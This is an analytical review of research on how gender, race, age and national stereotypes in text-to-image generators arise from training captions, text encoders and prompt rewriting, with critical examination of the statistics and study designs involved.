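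Men make up about 42% of the labelled people and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people make up about 28%, about four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier did not assign a race to more than half of the people, and it left white people unclassified more often than others, so 28% is probably too low. Only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women, so a caption is usually paired with one sex or the other.

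Girrbach and colleagues say the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default. That explanation applies fairly directly to a diffusion model, but CLIP's training objective corrects for a general surplus. The wording of captions may matter more. If people write "female surgeon" under a picture of a woman but only "surgeon" under a picture of a man, the unmodified word will be paired with men, which would be another case of reporting bias.

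### Captions about crime

The researchers also searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of the people in the matching pictures with its share overall, leaving out pictures with mixed or unclear labels. A change of +100% means the group's share is twice as high in the matching pictures as it is overall.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
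|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The people in these pictures may be judges, ministers or victims of an attack rather than criminals, since the word list includes "arrest", "prosecution", "corruption" and "terrorist". It also includes "battery", which must often refer to the kind in a phone. But CLIP learns from the pairing of image and caption, whatever the caption's writer meant. In the ideal formula, a share 3.06 times as large as expected adds log 3.06, or about 1.1, to the score between a group and a word, however rare the group is.

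Software that rates the tone of text gave similar results. Among non-neutral captions, it rated 40% of those for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any racial group. The shares for men and women were 33% and 21%. But a hate speech classifier gave higher scores to captions of women than to captions of men. Many of its high scores came from sexual content. Captions of women are thus more positive on average but also more often abusive, which an average alone would not show.

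Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model describe each person, then looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and weddings, flowers and pregnancy for White women. The model may have added associations of its own, so its descriptions are weaker evidence than the original captions.

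### How well the captions predict a model's gender bias

The researchers then compared gender in the data with gender in models, using words for social roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it and which showed only men or only women, then calculated the share showing women. They excluded words that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 from their main list.

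An adaptation of the Word Embedding Association Test for CLIP compares each word's average similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures per word with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, and counted the women. They then fitted a straight line to predict that count for each word from the share of women in the data.

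For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the fitted line explained 71% of the variance when the test pictures came from LAION, and 57% and 64% with pictures from two other sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the line explained 64% and 63%. The fit was worse for a second list of words, many of them adjectives that often describe things other than people. The researchers summarise these results by saying that the line explains 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

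Explained variance is a narrower idea than that summary suggests. If y is the model's figure for a word, ŷ the line's prediction and ȳ the average over all words, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

An R² of 0.64 means that the line fitted to the data accounts for 64% of the variation between words, measured in squared differences from the average. It doesn't mean that 64% of the stereotype about nurses comes from the data.

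A model can even exaggerate the differences between jobs in its data and still have a perfect R². Suppose women appear in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training pictures for four jobs, and the model draws women 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. These points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, but the model never draws women for the first job. Drawing 20% fewer women for every job would also leave R² unchanged.

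The main list comes from a dictionary database that contains words such as "aunt" and "uncle". Nearly any dataset would pair "aunt" with women, and nearly any model would learn that pairing, so such words presumably raise R² without revealing anything about stereotypes.

The result is a correlation, because nobody changed the captions and trained a new CLIP to see whether its associations changed. Pictures, captions and ordinary language all reflect the same society, so a different web dataset might predict CLIP's associations almost as well. The Stable Diffusion result suggests that this is a real possibility, because the figures from LAION-400M predicted its output about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Yet those versions were trained on parts of the later LAION-5B, and their text encoder learned from OpenAI's undisclosed image-caption pairs. Still, the captions are a very plausible cause,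 since both training methods reward a model for learning such pairings. A later section covers experiments that test this more directly by rebalancing the data.

The remaining 30–40% has several possible sources. A word can pick up an association indirectly, through other words that often appear in the same captions. The relationship is also not quite linear. Words that appear equally often with men and women tend to lean towards men in CLIP, though the ideal formula predicts a slight lean towards women, the less common sex in the data. In Stable Diffusion, many roles that are mostly female in the data still produce mostly images of men. But fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

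Girrbach and colleagues tried the same comparison for race and call the results inconclusive, because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white. For a given word, 100 pictures of men and women are enough for a usable estimate of the share of women, since chance alone would typically move a true 50% by about five points. If 7% of the people are Black, the same word would have about seven pictures of Black people, and chance could easily make that four or ten. For the smaller groups, it might have one picture or none. Uncertain race labels add more noise. Such noise lowers R² even if models learn racial associations as readily as gendered ones, so the result is weak evidence about whether they do.

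### Gender in online pictures and text

Girrbach and colleagues took their main list of roles from *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that compared pictures with text. Guilbeault's team collected the first 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, including occupations and roles such as "friend". Three online workers judged the gender of each face. A category scored −1 if all its faces were female, 0 if they were evenly divided, and 1 if all were male.

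For text, the researchers used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News. They scored each category by whether its embedding was closer to words such as "she" and "woman" or to words such as "he" and "man".

| Measure | Google News text | Google Images | US census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 2,986 categories | 0.03 | 0.14 | not available |
| Categories that lean male | 56% | 62% | not available |
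| Average score, 685 occupations | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The picture and text scores had a correlation of 0.5, so the two sources broadly match on which roles are male and which are female. The picture scores were more extreme in both directions.

Pictures are easier to compare with the census than with text because the picture and census scores both represent proportions. A picture score of 0.15 means that 57.5% of the faces are male, and a census score of 0.08 means that 54% of workers are male. The text score is a difference between distances, which Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled so that the most female and most male words scored −1 and 1. Before rescaling, the extremes were −0.42 for "chairwoman" and 0.33 for "guy". The finding that pictures are more extreme than text depends partly on this rescaling, though the researchers report that the finding also held with other ways of adjusting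 the scale.

Guilbeault and his colleagues repeated the comparison with Wikipedia's pictures, using WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images and captions. *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"* (Bri and Bayer, 2024), a review in the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, quotes the results from the study's supplement. In the pictures, 80% of 495 categories leaned male, and 68% of the faces across all 1,244 categories were male. Guilbeault gave rounded figures of 64% for Google and 60% for the film database IMDb in an interview for *Online images are making gender bias worse, research shows* (Fox, 2024). By these figures, Wikipedia's pictures have the highest share of men of the three.

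The study gives no good evidence that Wikipedia's articles are more balanced than its pictures. The text seemed much more balanced, with only 54% to 59% of categories leaning male, depending on the version of the embeddings. But Bri and Bayer point out that these embeddings were trained on Wikipedia combined with Gigaword, a collection of newswire text. Gigaword supplied 4.3 billion of the 5.6 billion words the study reported, so if those figures are right, roughly three quarters of the text was news. This does not affect the figures for Wikipedia's pictures.

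An editor who commented on the review suggested that copyright explains part of the surplus of men. Many pictures can go on Wikipedia only once they are about 95 years old, and older pictures show more men. Editors' choices and the shortage of biographies of women probably contribute too. A model trained on these pictures would learn the same pairings whatever their cause.

### Age

A second *Nature* paper, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), examined how old men and women look online. Workers assigned each face to one of seven age groups, such as 25–34 or 35–54. In Google Images, women looked on average 0.37 of an age group younger than men. On Wikipedia, across 1,251 categories, the gap was 0.71. These figures don't convert into years, because the age groups span different numbers of years.

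For celebrities, the researchers calculated actual ages from birth dates and dated photographs. Women were 3.27 years younger than men in Wikipedia's pictures, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 6.5 years younger on IMDb. Wikipedia's age gap is smaller than Google's for celebrities but larger for social roles. One possible reason is that an encyclopaedia illustrates roles with portraits of eminent men, often late in their careers, while IMDb mostly shows actors.

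The US workforce shows no systematic age difference between men and women, so the pictures of occupations are misleading. The celebrity pictures may be accurate. If film studios hire younger women and older men, even accurate photographs on IMDb can teach a model that women on screen are young.

Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 3,495 categories. This compares different roles, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", so it doesn't establish that the model associates female doctors with younger ages than male doctors. A test of GPT-4o mini compared résumés within the same occupations, and those it wrote for women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years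 less experience than those for men's names. A language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator could therefore add an age gap before the generator's own training has any effect.

These collections show that a developer who collects pictures from popular sites is likely to collect the same imbalances, but none of them is a record of what a particular image generator trained on. Google's first 100 results date from 2020 and reflect its ranking as well as what is on the web.

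### Rare groups and wrong associations

Researchers disagree about how much of a generator's bias comes from having too few training pictures of a group, and how much from pictures that show the group in the wrong contexts. The answer affects the remedy, since adding pictures at random would help with scarcity but might repeat the wrong contexts. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BiasIG*, a benchmark of 47,040 prompts, that scarcity can't fully explain the bias.

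If a group is merely scarce, they reason, a generator should draw too few of its members whatever the prompt. They call this "ignorance". If the generator draws too many white people for "a rich person" and too few for "a poor person", it must have learned an association, which they call "discrimination". They measured the balance between the two with pairs of opposite prompts. Let p and q be a group's share of the pictures for the favourable and the unfavourable prompt, p′ and q′ its real-world shares, and k a weight. Each pair contributes

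α = k [ (p − p′)² + (q − q′)² ]

The score, η, starts at 0.5. It rises by α if the two shares differ from the real-world figures in opposite directions and falls by α if they differ in the same direction. Luo and colleagues tested eight generators, and all of them leaned towards "discrimination", scoring between 62.5 and 65.7 on a scale with a midpoint of 50. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 64.0.

This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of scarcity, in which a generator draws the majority group for every prompt. It does not measure how much of the bias comes from scarcity, because η depends on the real-world share used for comparison. Suppose a group appears in 1% of the training pictures of rich people and 9% of those of poor people, and the generator copies these shares exactly. If the group's real share is 5%, the 1% figure is too low and the 9% figure too high, so η rises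 by 0.0032k. If its real share is 13%, both figures are too low, and η falls by 0.016k, five times as much, even though the data and the generator are the same.

The published scores also combine sex, race and age. Luo and colleagues interpret them mainly in terms of race, but a generator could score above 50 because it draws young people for "attractive" and old people for "unattractive". In their example, SDXL drew white people in 95% of its pictures of "an attractive person" and young people in all of them. Without the figures for "an unattractive person", a reader can't tell whether SDXL associates these groups with attractiveness or draws them by default.

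Luo and colleagues' other argument concerns PixArt-Σ, a generator trained on a much smaller dataset. The people it drew by default matched population figures less closely than the other generators' did, yet its η of 64.9 was close to theirs. Luo and colleagues conclude that discrimination depends on the associations in the data, not the amount of data. But a smaller dataset doesn't necessarily contain a smaller share of any group. If a developer keeps one picture in ten at random, Black people will make up about the same percentage as before, with the same captions. PixArt-Σ also has a different design and text encoder, so one comparison can't isolate the effect of data size.

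Scarcity can also cause wrong associations. A dataset with millions of pictures of white people will show them in nearly every job, mood and income bracket, but if it has only a few thousand of another group, many may come from charity appeals or war reports, and the model has little else to learn from. LAION-400M seems to have both problems. Middle Eastern people are a small part of the dataset, and their share triples among images whose captions contain a crime word. More pictures of Middle Eastern dentists and schoolteachers would make the group less rare and weaken the association with crime.

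Luo and colleagues suggest that some failures likely occur because the training data contain too few relevant pictures. When they asked SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, 51% of the pictures showed women, but 22% did when the prompt specified a South Asian player. They suggest that the training data contain few South Asian women athletes. They also attribute poor results for pictures of couples and other relationships to a lack of varied pictures with several people in them.

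BiasIG examines only the generators' output, so it can't show what was in their training data. An experiment could separate the effects of scarcity and association by training four small generators, each on a different dataset. A group would make up either 2% or 20% of the people in each dataset, and would appear either evenly across topics or mostly in pictures of poverty. If scarcity matters on its own, generators trained on the 2% datasets should draw the group too rarely, even when its training pictures cover every topic evenly. If association matters on its own, generators trained mostly on poverty pictures of the group should show it in poverty too often, even when it makes up 20% of the people in the dataset.

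## How a stereotype described in words becomes a picture

A belief about librarians that exists only in text can reach a picture in two ways. A language model can write it into the prompt, for example by adding a cardigan the user didn't ask for. Or the text encoder can give "librarian" an embedding similar to those of "cardigan" and "bun". Captioned training images then determine what the cardigan looks like, and they supply a face if the prompt doesn't describe one. In the best-documented case, which paired ChatGPT with DALL-E 3, ChatGPT supplied many of the clothes and props. Most of the skew in sex, and apparently all of the skew in skin colour, arose after ChatGPT wrote the prompt.

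### From the request to the finished picture

When a user asks for a picture of a typical librarian, many commercial systems first use a language model to expand the request into something like "a middle-aged librarian in a cardigan and glasses, standing between tall wooden shelves". The expanded request specifies the librarian's age and clothes but not their sex or skin colour. The added details come from the language model's training text, its later tuning and the developer's instructions.

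The text encoder turns the expanded prompt into a list of embeddings, roughly one for each word. It can add associations that the prompt doesn't state. If its training text often describes librarians as women, the embedding of "librarian" may resemble that of "woman", even if some of that text criticises the stereotype.

The image generator uses the embeddings through attention, a calculation that sets how much each part of the picture takes from each word. For part i of the unfinished picture and word j, the weight is

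a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i is a vector computed from that part of the picture, k_j is a vector computed from the word's embedding, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the words. Take the area where the librarian's chest will be, and suppose that the scores inside the exponentials are 3 for "cardigan", 2 for "librarian" and 0 for "library". The weights are then about 71%, 26% and 4%. Without "cardigan" in the prompt, the weight of "librarian" rises to 88%, and the clothes depend mostly on what the generator has learned to draw for that word.

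An encoder trained only on text can learn from novels that librarians wear cardigans, but not what a cardigan looks like. The diffusion model learns that from pictures with "cardigan" in their captions. It may then also draw cardigans for words with embeddings similar to that of "cardigan". In principle, it could put librarians in cardigans even if no training picture showed a librarian wearing one. Researchers could test this by removing every captioned picture of a librarian from the training data and checking whether the model still draws librarians in cardigans.

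Researchers can also use attention weights to look for stereotypes inside a generator. In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) used them to map which areas of a Stable Diffusion picture respond to a given word, even one that is not in the prompt. They measured the overlap between the area for a gender and the area for a profession, then divided it by the total area that either covers. They treat a high ratio as a sign that the model has tied the two ideas together. But "woman" and "nurse" can both describe the same figure, so their areas should overlap in an unbiased model too. Checking whether "nurse" overlaps more with "woman" than with "man" would be more informative.

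### What different encoders learn from

Developers have used several kinds of text encoder, and each has a different provenance.

| Encoder | Learned from | Generators that use it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and its open copy, OpenCLIP | Image–caption pairs | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 |
| T5 and Flan-UL2 | Mostly web text | Imagen, Kandinsky 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts pictures | Very large text corpora, pictures and conversations | Qwen-Image |

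Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, two widely used open generators, combine CLIP encoders with T5.

CLIP's associations reflect what people write under pictures, and those captions seldom mention that a librarian is strict or lonely. Google trained T5 on C4, a collection of cleaned web text in which wikipedia.org was the second-largest site, so an encyclopaedia article without illustrations can affect how a generator with a T5 encoder represents "librarian". The language models in newer systems have learned from far more text, and developers have also tuned them on conversations.

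This extra knowledge of language seems to make pictures follow the prompt better without making them less stereotyped. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reports that generators built on language models followed prompts more closely than other generators, but their pictures had a larger demographic skew, whether the prompts were simple or complex. Qwen-Image had the highest bias score. The systems also differ in their training pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoder.

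In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers removed only the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers of these systems usually place before the user's request. It tells the language model to interpret and expand what the user wrote. Without it, the embeddings of neutral prompts had weaker gender associations, and the text decoded from them contained fewer words linked to demographic bias. A system prompt can therefore lead the encoder to associate "a librarian" with a gender, even if the system never produces a rewritten prompt that anyone could read.

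In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the text embeddings stay fixed while the picture takes shape. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, text and picture pass through the same layers and alter each other. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where a demographic attribute enters the picture. They ran each model twice from the same random noise, with two prompts that named the same occupation but a different sex or race. They then copied the picture's activations at a single layer from one run into the other and measured how far the result moved towards the first run's picture. A few layers had much more effect than the rest. In FLUX.1, layer 2 mainly set the layout, layer 18 took in the most from the demographic word, and layer 54 spread the result across the picture.

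Chen and colleagues also tracked Stable Diffusion 3's text representation when the prompt named only an occupation. Early in image generation, it became more like the representation of a prompt with the stereotypical attribute than one with the opposite attribute. They conclude that the emerging picture feeds the stereotype back into the text representation. This is plausible, but the text representation might shift that way without any influence from the picture. To rule that out, they would have to block the route from picture to text and repeat the test.

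### When the language of a prompt changes the picture

An encoder represents the language of a prompt as well as its meaning, and the language alone can bring in a stereotype. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, had native speakers translate prompts such as "a photo of a German woman" into 13 languages. The prompts covered 171 nationalities and other cultural groups, which made 1,539 prompts in each of 14 languages, including English. The researchers gave them all to seven image generators and scored each picture by

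cos(e, g) − cos(e, l)

where e is the picture's embedding, g is the average embedding of all pictures of the group named in the prompt, and l is the average for all prompts in the same language. A negative score means that the picture looks more like the typical result for the language than like the typical picture of the group.

Six of the seven generators had negative averages, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for SDXL. Snowy forests were common in pictures from Finnish prompts, and one Stable Diffusion model included trees in more than 68% of the pictures it made from those prompts. A Finnish prompt for a Kenyan woman could therefore produce a picture of her among snow-covered firs. More than a fifth of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 made from Amharic prompts had features such as sand or dry ground. Kandinsky 3 tended to produce dreamlike scenes with butterflies for languages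 it handled poorly, and these scenes are hard to trace to any stereotype about people.

Many pictures with Finnish captions on the web were probably taken in Finland. A model trained on only a few of these captions may learn what they have in common before it learns what the words mean. Holtermann and colleagues give a similar explanation, that encoders fall back on the form of a prompt when they have had too little training in its language. The results for AltDiffusion, the only generator with a positive average, support this. Its developers trained it for several languages, but not for Hindi, Amharic or Finnish. It followed the meaning of most prompts, but in those three languages the prompt's language tended to influence the images more than its meaning did.

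The researchers also made pictures from intermediate layers of two text encoders. In both the caption-trained OpenCLIP and the text-trained Flan-UL2, the influence of the prompt's language grew in later layers. With Flan-UL2 it then weakened for European languages but kept growing for most Asian languages. Training an encoder on text doesn't seem to be enough by itself to weaken this influence. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use T5, which was trained almost entirely on English, and the prompt's language still strongly influenced their pictures in several cases.

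Holtermann and colleagues report that every generator except AltDiffusion had a "strong" tendency of this kind in at least two languages. They define "strong" as the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter had to qualify, however small the effect. The trees and sand are better evidence that the effect is large enough to see.

### Which stereotypes can be drawn

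Text can describe a group as kind or lazy, but neither word specifies what to draw. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) separated the stereotypes that a picture can show from those it can't. It started with the 1,994 attributes in SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities that researchers had compiled with the help of language models. Three annotators judged whether an image could depict each attribute, and the study kept only the 385 (19%) that all three considered depictable. These included "sombrero" and "poor", which a viewer has to infer from clothes and surroundings, but not "talkative" or "unintelligent".

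The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities, with prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality. Annotators saw each picture without being told the nationality. They also saw a list that mixed the group's drawable stereotypes with an equal number of random drawable attributes, and they marked the ones they could see. This produced judgements on 40,057 combinations of picture and attribute. If annotators saw an attribute n times for a nationality and marked it k times, its likelihood is k/n. The score for the nationality is

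θ = average likelihood of its stereotypes / average likelihood of the random attributes

On average, stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as random ones. The ratio was 27 for Nigerians. For some groups, including Swedes and Togolese, annotators marked none of the random attributes, which makes the ratio infinite. One or two marks for random attributes can therefore change a group's ratio a great deal.

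The random attributes also make a weak comparison. "Dark skin" is on the list for Sudanese people, many of whom have dark skin, so an accurate portrait raises the score. The random list might contain "elephant" or "champagne", which would rarely appear in any portrait. Comparing how often the same attribute appears for different nationalities would be more revealing. "Poor" is a clearer case of stereotyping, since annotators marked it in about half of the judgements on pictures of Bangladeshis, although the prompts had not mentioned money.

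In a second test, Jha and colleagues added a stereotypical attribute to some prompts and a non-stereotypical one to others, then used CLIP embeddings to compare the resulting pictures with those from the plain prompt. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain pictures were closer to the stereotypical ones than to the non-stereotypical ones. The added attribute sometimes made little difference. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while pictures of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different.

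These results don't establish that the model learned the stereotypes from text other than image captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's encoder, which learned from captions, so the captions could have been enough. *ViSAGe* also sent its prompts straight to the generator. In a system that rewrites prompts first, a language model could replace a trait that can't be drawn, such as "intelligent", with objects that can, such as glasses and a stack of books.

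### Librarians and curators in ChatGPT

A researcher needs to see the rewritten prompts to find out what each stage adds. In *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*, Spennemann (2025) saved the prompts that ChatGPT-4o wrote and the pictures that DALL-E 3 made from them. Spennemann asked ChatGPT to think about a type of library or museum and show "a typical librarian" or "a typical curator" inside it, then recorded the apparent sex, age and ethnicity of each person in the pictures.

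| ChatGPT's prompt contained | Women drawn | Men drawn | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 37 | 3 | 8% |
| A man | 2 | 37 | 95% |
| "Male or female" | 24 | 28 | 54% |
| A blazer, but no stated sex | 5 | 99 | 95% |
| A tailored suit, but no stated sex | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| A cardigan or similar clothing for either sex | 15 | 11 | 42% |
| No indication of sex | 104 | 308 | 75% |
| All prompts | 187 | 493 | 73% |

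When ChatGPT specified one sex, it chose women and men about equally often. It didn't indicate a sex in 412 of the 680 prompts, and DALL-E produced 308 of the 493 men from those prompts. Spennemann estimates that about 70% of librarians and curators in English-speaking countries are women, so most of the surplus of men arose after ChatGPT had written the prompt. The study can't separate the effect of DALL-E's text encoder from that of its image generator, because both operate after the prompt is written.

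The paper's numbers are inconsistent. For prompts with no indication of sex, the text gives the share of men as 84.9%, but the table has 308 of 412, or 74.8%. For prompts that specified a sex, the text gives the share of women as 77.8%, but the table has 40 of 79, or 50.6%. The table is the safer source, since its rows and columns add up. The number of pictures is 770 in the abstract, 640 in the description of the method and 680 in the results. When discussing the source of the bias, the paper describes the 250 million image–caption pairs used to train the first DALL-E, but that description does not apply to DALL-E 3.

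The high share of men in the images from blazer prompts may have more to do with curators than with blazers. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) shows that 97 of 230 prompts for curators specified a blazer and no other clothing. If these make up most of the 104 blazer prompts in the table, the share of men would be about 95% anyway, because DALL-E 3 drew nearly all curators as men. The word "blazer" didn't simply mean a man, since ChatGPT also put blazers in many of its prompts when Spennemann asked for women. To isolate the blazer's effect, someone would have to compare copies of the same prompt with and without the word.

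Spennemann ran a small test of this kind with a prompt that offered "a tailored suit or a chic dress". Ten attempts produced eight men, one woman and one mixed pair. Ten attempts with the dress listed first produced seven men, one woman, one mixed pair and a pair of men. Word order made almost no difference, and the images rarely showed a woman even though the prompt mentioned a dress.

Other ordinary words may have more influence. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes natural-sounding prompts while software steers it towards wording that produces the most skewed pictures. The paper concludes that correcting explicit demographic terms is not enough, because bias also comes from the wider associations of words.

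Only 7 of the 680 pictures showed anyone who was not white. Six showed a person with Asian features and one showed a person with Hispanic features. None of ChatGPT's prompts mentioned ethnicity. About 86% of US librarians and curators are white, so DALL-E 3 exaggerated a real majority.

DALL-E 3 sometimes departed from a prompt even when the prompt was specific. In the study of prompt fidelity, Spennemann checked 710 attributes in pictures of curators and of women in cultural jobs, and 15.6% were wrong. DALL-E 3 left out glasses for only about 4% of the prompts that asked for them, but it was much less reliable with age. ChatGPT estimated from the pictures that 19 of 58 curators described as middle-aged looked under 30.

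Writing the prompt and generating the image can each add the same stereotype, such as a curator with a clipboard. ChatGPT put a clipboard, notebook or tablet in about two thirds of its prompts for curators. Of the 73 prompts that mentioned none of these, 39 still produced an image of a curator holding a clipboard or tablet.

### Which model drew the curators

Spennemann and Robinson (2025), in *When Generative AI Goes to the Museum*, extended the set of curator pictures to 350, with 50 for each of seven types of museum. Only eight (2.3%) showed women. (The abstract gives 3.5%, which is eight out of 230 and probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.) In the countries with figures for curators or similar staff, women make up between 49% and 72% of them.

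Two different models probably made the pictures, although the paper attributes them all to DALL-E. Spennemann and Robinson generated 230 of them on 9–11 March 2025 and the other 120 on 20–22 September. According to Spennemann's paper on prompt fidelity, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a new image generator in late March. The September pictures therefore almost certainly came from the new generator.

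The change of model matters most for comparisons between types of museum. All the pictures of art, fashion, natural history and social history museums date from March, while 80% of the pictures of maritime, science and technology museums date from September. Curators in maritime and technology museums looked older than those in social history museums. The age difference could reflect a stereotype about ships and machines, or the change of model.

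The newer model doesn't seem to have drawn more women. The published percentages for men in fashion museums are only possible if there were 43 men, so seven of the eight women were in the fashion museum pictures, which date from March. That leaves at most one woman in the 120 September pictures. But those pictures were all of maritime, science and technology museums, where a generator might draw more men than elsewhere.

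### Pictures that don't match the popular stereotype

The stereotypical librarian in English-speaking countries is an older white woman, and Spennemann describes curators in popular culture as white and usually female. The generated pictures showed mostly young men, whereas older women should have been common if generators simply illustrated what people write about these professions. DALL-E 3 drew young people for 59% of the prompts that didn't mention age, although only 22% of US librarians in 2017 were under 35.

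Combining the two professions makes the mismatch look larger than it is for librarians. The 680 pictures seem to include the 230 curators from March, of whom at most eight were women. If so, about 180 of the other 450 pictures, or 40%, show women librarians. That is still far below women's share of US librarians, which is more than 80%, but women are nearly absent only from the pictures of curators.

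Other tests have produced the stereotypical librarian, though not consistently. Ito and Grimes (2026), in *Occupational identities in the age of generative AI*, gave gender-neutral prompts to ChatGPT, DALL-E, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. The pictures often showed white women with glasses and cardigans. The results varied with the model version and the language of the prompt. Prompts in Brazilian Portuguese tended to give a more representative picture of the profession than prompts in American English.

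Spennemann suggests that ChatGPT's training led it to associate professional jobs with men, regardless of who does them. But when ChatGPT explicitly chose a gender, it split evenly between women and men, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. A general preference for men in DALL-E 3 doesn't explain the pictures either, because OpenAI's system card describes the people it draws by default as white, young and female. The pictures of librarians and curators match that default in age and race, but the tendency to show men must come from something more specific to the professions or their surroundings.

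Spennemann and Robinson suspect that the model learned what curators look like from generic stock photographs of well-dressed people, because pictures of real curators at work are rare. The generated pictures fit this idea, as most of the men had styled hair and neat beards and could have come from a fashion advertisement. Filters that select attractive training pictures could have had a similar effect. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but they can't be checked without access to OpenAI's data.

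ChatGPT's written descriptions were closer to reality than its pictures. When Spennemann and Robinson asked it to describe a typical curator, it said that men dominated art and natural history museums, while social history and fashion museums had many women. Yet its pictures of fashion museums showed 43 men and seven women. What a language model has learned about a profession can affect a picture only through the prompt or the embeddings, and ChatGPT usually left the curator's sex out of the prompt.

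### Rewriting can add a stereotype or remove one

OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3 also rewrote prompts, and it returned the new wording with each picture. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used it to generate pictures of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things, such as cooking at home or playing football. The interface changed a request for a Saudi couple cooking into a prompt for a Middle Eastern couple in traditional Saudi attire, preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns.

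The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the rewritten prompts for cooking and 32% for drinking coffee, but in 4% for football and 1% for working on a laptop. People wore traditional dress in 31% of the DALL-E 3 pictures. The word appeared in the rewritten prompts for 50.3% of these pictures and 16.6% of the others.

Rewriting probably explains part of the traditional dress, but less than the gap between those two percentages suggests. In a prompt about cooking, "traditional" may describe the food. Cooking scenes also had more traditional dress and more uses of the word, which would produce a gap even if the word had no effect on clothes. About half of the pictures with traditional dress came from prompts without the word, so the dress in those pictures must have come from other wording or from the image generator.

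Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar regional patterns, with traditional dress in 26% of its pictures, but its interface did not reveal any rewritten prompts. Across both models, 70% of the pictures of people from the Middle East and North Africa showed traditional dress, including some pictures of people jogging.

Alsudais also tested software that scores how well a picture matches its prompt. When the prompt named a country, CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN and the language model GPT-4.1 mini all gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. When Alsudais removed the country's name, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored pictures with ordinary clothes higher. A developer who made several pictures and kept the highest-scoring one would therefore tend to keep the stereotypical one, even if the prompt and the generator had offered alternatives.

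The same image generator can receive very different rewritten prompts. Those in Alsudais's study often contained words such as "Asian", "Black", "Hispanic" or "diverse", while none of ChatGPT's 680 prompts for librarians and curators mentioned ethnicity. Such words are more likely to appear when the request names a country, which may explain much of the difference. The developer's instructions to the rewriting model could also have changed.

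With suitable instructions, rewriting prompts can make pictures less stereotyped. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models modify prompts for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The pictures became more varied and closer to population statistics, with no change to the generators. The method worked best with the less advanced generators, and with elaborate prompts the results sometimes departed from what the user wanted. It was less successful for disability. A language model can add a wheelchair to a prompt, but the generator must have learned from captioned pictures what a librarian using one looks like.

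## Whether image generators exaggerate their training data

The first versions of Stable Diffusion appear to exaggerate the gender imbalances in their training data by about 13 percentage points. This figure shrinks by roughly two thirds when researchers compare the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resemble the prompts. The generator's settings may explain some of the rest. The linear fit between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion doesn't measure exaggeration.

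### A measure of amplification

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with the part of LAION-5B it was trained on. For one occupation, let G be the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Amplification is then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive result means that the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures are.

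The main example is engineers. Women appear in 25% of the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption, but in only 10% of the pictures the model generates. These shares are 25 and 40 points below 50%, so the amplification is 15 points.

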